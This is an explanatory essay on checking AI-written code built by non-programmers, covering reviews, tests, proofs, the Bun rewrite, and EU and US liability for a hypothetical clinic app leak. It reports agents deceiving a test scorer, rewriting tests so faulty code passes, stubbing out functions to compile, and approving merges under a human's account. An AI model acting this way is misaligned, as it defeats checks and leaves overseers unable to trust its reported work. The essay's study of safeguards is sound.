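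Even low rates add up over a project. If every request carried the same independent risk, a builder who made 20 requests would have about a 15% chance of at least one dishonest result at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% (1 − 0.992²⁰). At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%, the chance would be about 81%. Choosing a better model therefore reduces the risk a lot, but the treasurer still wouldn't know which result to distrust.

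The check also has to be out of the agent's reach. Faisal reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Paying a programmer to read it

A programmer could open the treasurer's files and check what she can't judge, such as how the login works, which records the database will release, and whether a backup exists. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Drew-Lopez and Edeokoh describe such a case at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. A non-technical colleague in marketing had vibe coded a prototype, and when their team had to prepare it for wider use, they found serious weaknesses that prevented its safe release.

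The programmer would still need the treasurer's help. Code that works out a member's age on the day of payment looks sensible to someone who doesn't know that the club uses the member's age on 1 January. The two developers who graded Uddin's building-safety scripts had the same limitation, because neither was a safety specialist.

Paying a programmer to read all the code is expensive. The median application in the security audit of 200 live apps had 8,254 lines of code. At an illustrative speed of 300 lines an hour, reading it would take more than 27 hours and cost about £1,650 at £60 an hour. That is nearly a quarter of the £7,200 the club would collect if all 180 members paid the full fee. The next few feature requests could then put much of the review out of date.

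Companies can spread this cost over a permanent engineering team, and some require the team's approval. At the investment company Opto, anyone in design, finance or marketing may submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. An automatic safeguard prevents the change from merging into the main code until an engineer has reviewed and approved it. GitLab's *Operating Principles* set a stricter standard for approval: "Never merge code you don't fully understand or can't defend." By that standard, the treasurer could not approve her own app. The principles also require reviewers to test the code themselves, and a change that affects both the visible pages and the code behind them needs two reviews of each part.

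The best-known rule of this kind, reported at Amazon, may not exist. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues after a series of outages in early 2026. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents it discussed was related to AI, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

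British government guidance focuses more on the systems around the code. Computer Weekly reports that the Government Digital Service advises departments to protect the main copy of their code from unapproved changes, restrict access to the live system's passwords, and release software in stages, with tests and scans for vulnerabilities. According to the guidance, the better these protections are, the less a department needs to worry about AI coding assistants. The treasurer would have to rely on her coding service for most of these protections.

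### Shipping code that no person has read

Sign-off rules create a queue of work waiting for review. manager.dev's *When non-devs open PRs* reports that only 1–3% of product managers and designers using Linear, a tool for tracking software work, attached a pull request to a task assigned to them between June 2024 and June 2025. By June 2026 the figure was 8–10%, excluding pull requests that nobody attached to a task. Engineers are also producing more code with AI. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, describes review as the new constraint on software teams and reports that Anthropic has launched a set of review agents in response.

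Some teams have stopped requiring a human reviewer for every change. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) explain why the web-hosting company Vercel did so. One of its largest codebases, which includes its marketing site, documentation and sign-up pages, receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Waiting for approval held up urgent design changes and experiments. An agent now reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests by itself. The average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

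Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, uses a bot to assess how risky each change is. Deitke (2026) reports in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* that merge times there fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects. Duolingo also trained its engineers to use AI. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses AI to enforce its written engineering standards throughout development, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026).

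The faster merge times show that human review was slow, but they don't show how many faults reviewers used to catch. Duolingo's defect rate is more relevant, though it counts only the defects somebody noticed. These companies also have engineers who know the code and can reverse a bad change within minutes, while a club that ships unread code has nobody to do that.

Jha and colleagues rank coding agents from level 0 to level 5, partly by what a person still has to approve. At level 4, the agent works without step-by-step approval, but a person approves the finished result, such as a pull request. At level 5, people approve only the policies that govern the agent, and any exceptions. Vercel's unread changes are closer to level 5 in this respect, so it matters who set the policy and whether an agent can change or bypass it.

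The financial technology startup Bashi AI could not always tell whether a person had approved a change. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a paper by the startup's technical lead, Adam Manji. It covers 263 merges that needed a second person's approval. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as Manji's, and he had not kept track of which ones he had decided himself. The proposed remedy is to give agents their own accounts and prevent them from changing the approval settings.

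Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's agent, Copilot, has been able to approve pull requests since September. An approval under Copilot's name at least shows that an AI system gave it. If the treasurer's service displays a badge such as "reviewed", she should find out who or what reviewed the work.

### Asking another AI system

A second AI system can read the whole app in minutes. It should get the code and the club's rules, but not the first agent's explanation of its work, which could lead it into the same misreading.

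How much an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the kind of fault. In the trading experiment by Wang and colleagues, the AI judge spotted every program that followed the wrong strategy but none of the 55 silent failures, so it would probably detect fewer than about 5% of similar faults. An AI reviewer could well notice that the treasurer's app has no reduced fee, yet miss that it calculates the age on the wrong date.

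The security audit of 200 applications gives an idea of how many false alarms to expect. After its AI agents reported vulnerabilities, another agent tried to demonstrate each one with a harmless attack. The researchers confirmed 92% of the reports that passed this step. These confirmed vulnerabilities made up 56% of the initial reports. Some of the discarded reports may have described real flaws that the agent failed to demonstrate, but a successful demonstration makes a warning more credible.

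The treasurer can ask for the same thing by telling the reviewing agent to log in to a test copy of the app as one invented member and show her another member's phone number. If the number appears, she knows the flaw is real. She couldn't judge that from a report that the app "may have insufficient access control".

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they tend to overlook the same faults. Suppose that 300 changes each contain a fault, and a reviewer catches 80% of them and misses 60. If a second reviewer is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will catch 48 of those 60 and miss 12. But if it overlooks three-quarters of the faults that the first reviewer missed, 45 will get through.

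These numbers are invented, but Mehta did find several bugs that most or all of the models he tested repeatedly failed to fix. An AI reviewer from a different company may miss somewhat different bugs. It still has to rely on the same written rules, so it can't take into account that the club counts age on 1 January unless somebody has written that down.

### Checks that the treasurer can read

She can write down such rules as worked examples, each with an answer that she or the committee has decided in advance. For the 2027 season, three of them might be:

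| Member | Correct result | What the example settles |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 1 January 1962 | Pays £20 | A member who turns 65 on 1 January gets the reduced fee |
| Born on 2 January 1962 | Pays £40 | A member who turns 65 a day later does not |
| Pays £40, then resigns in June | The committee has to decide | Whether the club gives refunds |

The last example is useful even though it has no answer yet, because it exposes a missing rule before the agent makes one up. Examples like these could have caught the wrong sign in a fee formula and the agent's wrong choice of date. She needs more examples when there are more conditions. For instance, three ages, two types of membership and two joining dates make 12 combinations.

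An agent can turn the examples into automatic tests that she can still read:

```text
Given a member born on 2 January 1962
When the club charges fees for the 2027 season
Then the member pays £40
```

Some code connects each sentence to the app, and the agent writes that code too. If it gets the connection wrong, the test could pass whatever the app does. The treasurer can check this by changing £40 to £41 and running the test again. If it still passes, the test isn't checking the fee. She should also keep her own copy of the examples, because agents sometimes rewrite a test so that faulty code passes.

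A plain-language explanation of the code can reveal choices that she didn't know the agent had made. She could ask a new agent that hasn't seen her request to read the code and explain how it calculates the fee, including every date and fixed value. An answer such as "members who are 65 or over on the day they pay are charged £20" would show her that the date is wrong. The agent that wrote the code might just repeat her request. Even the new agent can misread the code, so she should test anything important in its answer by running an example.

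The user studies give some support to checks of this kind. In the small experiments by Virk and Liu, numbered steps seemed to help people notice a simple flaw, but not when each step came with alternatives. That suggests asking for a short list of steps without alternatives. The Auckland students, who could see exactly which case had failed, could usually repair a small planted bug.

Neither study tested whether non-programmers can come up with a good set of examples themselves, which is the harder part. Siddeeq and colleagues list evaluating safeguards as work researchers still need to do.

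### Proving that the code follows the rules

Worked examples cover only the members that somebody thinks of, whereas a proof can cover every possible member. In formal verification, somebody writes the specification in mathematical logic and then proves that the code always meets it. A program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof. For the club's fees, the specification might be:

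```text
For every member m:
    if age(m, 1 January) >= 65 then fee(m) = 20
    otherwise fee(m) = 40
```

If the code charges £20 only to members over 65, it breaks the specification for a member who is exactly 65, so no valid proof exists. Nobody needs to think of testing that case. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, as long as the checker is sound.

But the checker can't check whether the specification describes what the club wants. If it requires only that nobody aged 65 or over pays more than £20, an app that charges everyone nothing would meet it, and the proof would be valid. An app that never shows anyone an address would meet the requirement that members must not see each other's addresses, so the specification also has to say that the treasurer can see them. A proof also can't settle what should happen when somebody resigns in June, because the committee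 has to decide that.

The treasurer would therefore have to judge the specification, and she may find logical notation as hard to read as code. If an AI translates it into English for her, she has to check the translation, and worked examples are again the best way to do that.

A proof also has a limited scope. A proof about the fee calculation would not show whether strangers can read the database, and even a proof about the database rules would depend on the database software enforcing them correctly. For a small club, proving the whole app would take more work than the risk justifies. Proof makes more sense for small parts that many people share. For example, a coding service could prove the access rules in a standard membership template once and reuse them for thousands of clubs.

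### What checked the Bun rewrite

A rewrite of Bun in May 2026 shows how extensively code can be checked even when people have read only part of it. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The translation took 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in the project looking successful. But Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic trusts that version in a product many people use.

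The existing tests gave the project a clear definition of success. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new version the same way as the old one. On one version of Linux, they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he says that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The old program also served as a very detailed specification, since the new one was supposed to behave the same way.

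The speed of Bun's rewrite also helped. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because the original program keeps gaining features, so one estimated at nine months can take more than two years. Bun's took 11 days, which left little time for the original to gain features.

Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, supplied a limited form of proof. It rejects most code that could use a piece of memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes in the old version. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give its full guarantee. The compiler also cannot check whether the code does what Bun is supposed to do. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, some of them replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed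 the errors but did not do what the functions were meant to do.

At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They were told to assume the change was wrong, and they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. One noticed that code which had compiled and looked plausible would make Bun release memory while another component was still using it.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that runs in every version of a Zig program. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users get, so the instruction disappeared with it and the feature broke for some users, although it still worked for developers. Copies of the same model wrote and reviewed the code, which may help explain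 why they all missed these differences, though people could easily miss them too.

Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. By that measure the rewrite improved Bun, and it is good evidence that a team with other strong checks can responsibly ship code that nobody has read in full.

Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, was one of those checks. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. When he noticed agents undoing each other's work or writing long excuses for bad code, he changed their instructions. He confirmed that the tests were really running and read much of the new code beside the old. After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of AI security review and a system that has run Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret code and text files, 100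 billion times to look for faults. People review the repairs it proposes. At list prices, the AI work before the merge alone would have cost about $165,000.

The treasurer has no earlier version of the app to imitate, no collection of tests that experts built up over years, and nobody who would recognise an empty placeholder. An agent could write thousands of tests for her, but it would take the expected answers from the same incomplete request it used to write the app.

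She does have last year's membership list, which she kept by hand and which records what 180 real people paid. She can use it to check the app's fee rules, though it is a more limited check than the old version provided for Bun. She can copy the birth dates, membership types and payments into a test version of the app, leave out the names and addresses, and compare the fees it calculates with those the club charged. Each difference will be a fault in the app, a mistake in her list or a rule she forgot to mention. This comparison won't show who can read the members' addresses. To check that, she could pay a programmer to spend two or three hours examining the login, the database rules and the backups, instead of 27 hours reading everything.

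## Who answers when the software causes harm

A programmer who spends three hours on the club's app may still miss a leak, and somebody will have to answer for it. The club's app holds addresses and fees. A leak from a clinic's app can do more harm because it can also reveal why someone needed treatment.

### A clinic's booking app leaks its records

In a hypothetical case, a receptionist at a private physiotherapy clinic in Germany is tired of taking bookings by phone, so in January 2027 she describes a booking app to an AI platform. The platform's agent, which runs on another company's language model, writes the app, and the platform hosts it. Patients enter their name, phone number and reason for the visit. She tests it with two invented patients and puts the link on the clinic's website, which pleases her manager. In April a stranger discovers that anyone can get all 2,400 patients' records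 from the database because it lacks proper access rules, as Linkable's did.

| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | The records were private, but not that the database needed its own access rules | Kept real patients out until someone had checked the app |
| Clinic | It had a new booking page that collected patients' details | Required approval, and paid for a review, before any app received patient data |
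| Platform | Builders often leave databases open, but perhaps nothing about this app | Made the database refuse requests by default, or blocked publication |
| Model developer | Its model sometimes leaves out protections, but not that this app existed | Trained the model to write the rules or ask about them |

Any of the four parties might have prevented the leak, but none had all the relevant knowledge. The receptionist knew whose records were in the database, and the platform's engineers knew how databases leak. Each party's responsibility depends only partly on what it knew.

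### What the clinic owes its patients

The patients' best claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. It places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the clinic. The clinic must protect the records with security that suits the risk, and health data counts as especially sensitive. Article 25 closely fits this leak because it requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data is not open to an indefinite number of people.

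The clinic also needs a contract with any company that processes the records for it. A receptionist who signed up with her own email address may never have arranged one. Once the clinic learns of the leak, it normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the risk to patients is high, the clinic must tell them too.

Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it hard for the clinic to plead ignorance. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the court held that regulators can fine a company for a negligent breach even if its managers knew nothing about it. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked tax agency, it held that a leak does not by itself prove poor security, but that the controller has to prove its security was adequate. That would be hard for a clinic that never had the app checked. In *juris* (2024), it held that a controller cannot escape liability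 just by blaming somebody who acted under its authority, such as an employee.

Patients can claim for distress as well as financial loss. In November 2024, in a case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can itself count as damage. It suggested compensation of about €100. If all 2,400 patients won that much, the clinic would owe €240,000. Many would probably never claim, but a court might award more for health records than for a Facebook profile.

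The receptionist was working for the clinic, so she is not the controller, and the patients' GDPR claims are against her employer. The clinic might try to recover any compensation it pays from her, but German labour courts limit such claims. An employee generally owes nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and often the full amount for gross negligence. Her share would depend on what the clinic had told her about patient data, and perhaps on what the platform had promised about security.

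The platform hosts the records on the clinic's behalf, which makes it a "processor". Processors must also keep data secure, but they owe compensation only if they break the GDPR's duties for processors or ignore the controller's instructions. The platform would argue that the clinic was responsible for configuring its own database. The clinic would reply that the platform's agent wrote the configuration and that nobody at the clinic could read it. If a court finds both responsible, a patient can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

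The model developer may have no duties to the patients under the GDPR, because it wrote code for the database but did not handle the records people later put in it. That would change if the receptionist had pasted real records into the chat.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU is also changing its rules on defective products. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, whether installed or used online.

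The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its published text originally said "after 9 December 2026", which left out that day, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless somebody substantially modifies them. If an agent gave a booking app from November 2026 a feature that recommended exercises after surgery, the feature would change the app's purpose and create a new hazard, so the law would probably treat the app as a new product.

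A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In September 2026 Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed a law on 8 October, but that Austria had no government bill by 4 December. In a country without a new law, courts must read the old one in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private clinic.

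National laws will also differ. According to Lanphear and colleagues, the directive lets courts presume a defect when an injured person faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, but Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts. This change could make it easier to sue over software that nobody involved can explain.

### Why the new rules barely cover the leak

The directive gives the clinic's patients little protection. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a privacy breach alone, though a patient might have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness. If the app deleted the clinic's appointment records, the clinic could not claim under the directive, because it used that data professionally.

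The directive matters more if the app injures someone. Suppose it sends one patient another's exercise plan, and she tears a repaired tendon. The clinic would probably count as the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product or has one designed. Offering the app for free can still be a commercial activity.

The receptionist's lack of training would be no defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere rather than by what that manufacturer knew. This defence would hardly cover a mixed-up exercise plan. The clinic would also have to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the receptionist's chats with the agent. If it failed to, the court would presume that the app was defective.

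The platform could share liability as the maker of a defective component, such as a login or messaging service it supplied with the app. It would have a defence if the defect came from the clinic's instructions. It might also argue that it supplied only source code, which the directive treats as information, not a product, but that argument is weaker if the platform also runs the app.

The model developer's position is less clear. An AI system is itself a product under the directive, but to count as a component of another product, it has to be integrated into that product or connected to it. A model that only wrote the app is more like the machine that made a part than the part itself. If the finished app sends patients' questions to the model, the model looks much more like a component. No court has yet ruled on a case like this under the new rules.

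If several parties are liable, the patient can claim full compensation from any one of them. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what they owe her. Contract terms do not reduce it either, so a notice on the booking page that the clinic "accepts no liability" would not block a claim under the directive.

Claims based on carelessness still depend on national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed common rules for harm caused by AI, but it later withdrew them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

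### Private use, internal use and commercial supply

The same code can carry very different duties depending on who uses it.

| Use | Example | Product liability directive | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The receptionist tracks her own appointments at home | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply to purely personal activities |
| Internal | The clinic's staff share a rota | May apply | Probably does not apply | Applies to the clinic |
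| Free service to patients | Patients book online | Probably applies | Depends partly on whether they install an app or visit a website | Applies to the clinic |
| Commercial supply | Other clinics pay for the app | Applies | Applies if they install it, and to some connected online services | Applies to each clinic, and to the seller if it handles their records |

A business that builds its own rota app may be a manufacturer, even if it never gives the app to anyone else. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union counted people who develop a product "for their own use" as manufacturers, and the first use of a product in a commercial activity can count as putting it into service. This would matter mainly if the app injured somebody or damaged their property. Januschewsky, a communications specialist who builds his own tools with Claude Code, concludes that using software only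 internally does not make a business a manufacturer. He is surely right about his example, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but only because she did not develop ChatGPT.

The directive exempts open-source software, which anyone may use, study and change, only outside commercial activity. The receptionist could publish a hobby version of her code on GitHub without becoming liable, but a company that built the same code into a paid product would be liable for its defects.

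The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, such as phones, smartwatches and apps. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers that supply these products commercially. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. They must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

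The act's main security requirements start on 11 December 2027. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates, usually for at least five years. The act doesn't cover websites and online services unless they support a product that it covers, so it may not apply to the clinic's booking page. It would apply to a builder who sells an installable version to ten clinics. She would need somebody who could investigate an attack at short notice. If the app lacked a required protection, an injured patient could use that to establish a presumption that the app was defective.

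### The position in the United States

An American clinic would face a different mix of laws. Most clinics come under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which requires them to assess risks to electronic patient records and to sign a specific agreement with companies that store the records for them. A clinic must tell affected patients of a breach within 60 days of discovering it. Regulators can impose penalties, which are lower if the clinic could not have known about the problem even with reasonable care. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they would have to bring claims, such as negligence, under state law.

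State law also governs product liability, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed because they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Product liability is much harder to apply to a leak that causes only distress or financial loss.

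Congress may change model developers' liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft is not law, and it might not help the clinic's patients, since a court would have to decide whether writing an insecure app for a willing customer counts as an action against the patients.

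### What platform terms assign to users

Platforms usually try to settle who is responsible in advance through their terms. In the dispute over its database flaw, Lovable maintained that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe required users to evaluate the model's output before using it, with human review where appropriate. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

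Under a cap like that, a clinic that paid $25 a month could recover at most $300 from its supplier, however much it owed its patients. Courts may refuse to enforce some limits. A large hospital could negotiate a higher cap, but a receptionist who clicks "I agree" doesn't have that bargaining power.

The patients never agreed to the terms, so the terms cannot take away their rights. But they can determine who bears the cost in the end. The clinic might have to pay the patients in full and be unable to recover any of the money from the platform.

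A duty to review output also assumes that the user can review it. Fay Sears, head of information security at Semble, argues in SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* that vibe-coding companies should prompt or caution users to stay vigilant. Such a warning is more useful on the "publish" button than in the terms of service, and would be better still if it described the specific problem, such as "anyone can read the table called patients".

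### Registers, risk tiers and named owners

Organisations faced a version of this problem with spreadsheets. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, advised banks that rely on spreadsheets and other desktop tools to have policies for controlling them. The Bank of England went further in its 2023 principles for managing the risks of mathematical models. It expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank each by risk and make somebody responsible for it. Microsoft offers companies a kit for similar oversight of the apps that staff build on its Power Platform. Companies can use it to list the apps, ask their makers to justify them and help find those whose makers have left.

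The clinic could do this with a one-page register. Each entry would list the app, its owner, the data it holds, who can use it, the company that hosts it and the date of its last review. The clinic could use simple risk tiers, for example, to decide how much checking each app needs.

| What the app does | Example | What it needs before use |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only invented data, on the builder's own account | A prototype of the booking page | Nothing |
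| Helps colleagues, with no personal data | A cleaning checklist | An entry in the register and a named owner |
| Holds staff details | A rota | A manager's approval and a basic check of logins and backups |
| Holds patient data, takes payments or affects treatment | The live booking app | A professional developer's review, a data protection check and a plan for maintenance |

However finished the prototype looks, a professional needs to approve it before any real patient enters a name. The clinic should also reconsider an app's tier whenever the app gains new data, new users or new abilities, such as sending messages. Otherwise a cleaning checklist could gradually turn into a record of which patients had infections without anyone reviewing the change.

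A register works only if the people responsible can act on it. SC Media UK cites research by the security company Checkmarx in which 75% of firms admitted they sometimes or frequently deploy code they know is vulnerable. Checkmarx sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in the result. Still, a reviewer who finds a problem needs the authority to delay the launch. The named owner needs at least the ability to take the app offline and a budget for help.

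### Open-source rules and professional codes

Open-source projects have had to decide who answers for AI-written code because they accept changes from strangers. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires a person to sign off on each contribution. Its guidance on coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding that signature, because only a human can certify that the project has the right to use the code. The person who submits the code must review it and take full responsibility for it.

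The LLVM project, which makes widely used tools for building software, adopted a similar policy in 2026. Contributors may use AI but must read the output before asking anyone else to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. In 2025, the QEMU project, which makes a program that imitates computer hardware, decided to decline all AI-generated contributions because its maintainers doubted that anyone could vouch for their legal origin.

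By these standards, the receptionist could not submit her booking code to Linux or LLVM. The rules are partly meant to protect reviewers, who would otherwise spend hours reading changes that took a minute to generate and that the sender could not explain. A clinic's patients have no such reviewer unless the clinic appoints one.

Professional codes place a similar duty on the people who might fill that role. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (2018) requires members to work only in areas where they are competent and to evaluate systems thoroughly, including their risks. BCS, the British professional body for computing, also has a rule about competence. A developer who approved the booking app after a glance, or who knew nothing about securing health records, would not meet either code.

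A receptionist is unlikely to belong to a professional computing body, so it cannot discipline her. But the Association for Computing Machinery intends its code of ethics to guide "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which includes someone who puts 2,400 patients' records online. She could be competent without being able to read code, if she recognises that she cannot judge whether the app is safe and finds someone who can.

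### Is anyone to blame?

The law can make the clinic pay even if nobody there deserves much blame. Moral responsibility usually requires some knowledge and control, and people have little of either when an AI system writes their software.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, its makers gradually lose that ability, and its operator may never have had it. Nobody can then fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) lists responsibility gaps among the risks of vibe coding, along with black-box code.

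The booking app fits Matthias's argument only in part. Nobody could have predicted exactly what code the agent would write. But the finished code did not change on its own, and a competent programmer could have read it and tested the database before any patient used the app. Nobody understood the app because nobody had read its code, and the clinic could have fixed that by paying a programmer for a few hours of work.

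When no one is clearly at fault, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice for that kind of emergency.

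The receptionist could easily end up in the same position. She wrote the prompts and published the app, so accounts of the leak will probably start with her, and platform terms that make the user responsible reinforce this. Even the clinic's register could make things worse if it lists her as the owner but she has no way to get the app checked.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to prevent this by setting two conditions for human control. One of these, "tracking," requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. The booking app fails this condition because patients' privacy is a reason to refuse a stranger's request, and the database does not refuse it.

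The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. No one among the four parties that contributed to the app meets both requirements. The receptionist may accept that she is responsible for the app, but she doesn't understand its database. The platform's engineers understand the database but have never heard of the clinic. The manager meets neither requirement.

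A developer could satisfy the tracing condition by reviewing the app before launch, knowing it would hold patient records, and putting their name to the approval. So the clinic needs someone with the right knowledge who accepts the job, but not every builder has to learn programming.

### Blaming the person who knows least

One practical objection to holding the receptionist responsible is that it would protect no one. Blame can make people more careful only if they know what to be careful about. She did not know that database rules existed, so fear of punishment could not have led her to write any, though it might have led her to hide the app from her manager.

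In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For common flaws, that is often the platform. The German analysis found 7,403 Lovable projects sending out email addresses. Lovable could change one default setting for everybody, whereas hiring a programmer for three hours per project, at £60 an hour, would cost about £1.3 million in total, and all those builders would first have to realise that they needed a programmer.

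That is a strong argument for making platforms bear more of the cost, but it does not completely clear the receptionist. She chose to collect real patients' details with an app that nobody qualified had checked, even though leaving out the database rule was not her decision. She could have kept using the phone for another week while someone looked at the app. She could have made that choice without understanding databases, knowing only that the records were private and that she could not tell whether they were safe.

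Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harmed a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know the danger, but would have known if he had read a recent medical journal. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the injury or only for failing to keep up. The receptionist's case raises the same question, but she has a better excuse than the doctor, who trained for years and knew that he had to keep up with research.

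How much blame she deserves therefore depends on what she had reason to suspect. If the platform had warned her that the patient table was public and she had published anyway, she would deserve a lot. If it had assured her that its apps were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", as Lovable told its users in 2025, she would deserve much less, and the company would be responsible for that assurance. If she had asked her manager to pay for a review and he had told her to launch without one, he would deserve most of the blame for that decision.

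## Whether delegation raises or lowers the need for understanding

People disagree about whether a builder will need to know more or less as agents take over more of the work. The main arguments for "more" are decades old and come from writers on industrial plants, programming teams and mathematical notation, while those for "less" come from people who build or use coding agents today.

### The hard cases left to people

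The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the people who run industrial plants when computers take over the controls. Her argument has three premises:

- Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people.
- People then have to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary running.
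- Skills and knowledge fade without practice, and automation takes most of the practice away.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge concludes that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Suppose a programmer used to fix 100 faults a year, five of them hard. If an AI agent now fixes the 95 easy ones, the programmer still has to fix the five hard ones but no longer learns from fixing the others.

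Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for choosing which decisions to reject. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to people who supervise AI agents in office work. Her argument also fits the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed them.

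Her point about lost practice applies to professionals, not to the treasurer, who never had the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Willison resembles those operators because he no longer reads every line of code but still can. *Build to Last* (2025), from the teaching organisation fast.ai, raises a concern about junior engineers who vibe code their way through problems without understanding the solutions. The trial in which engineers learned less about a Python library when an AI helped them gives that concern some support.

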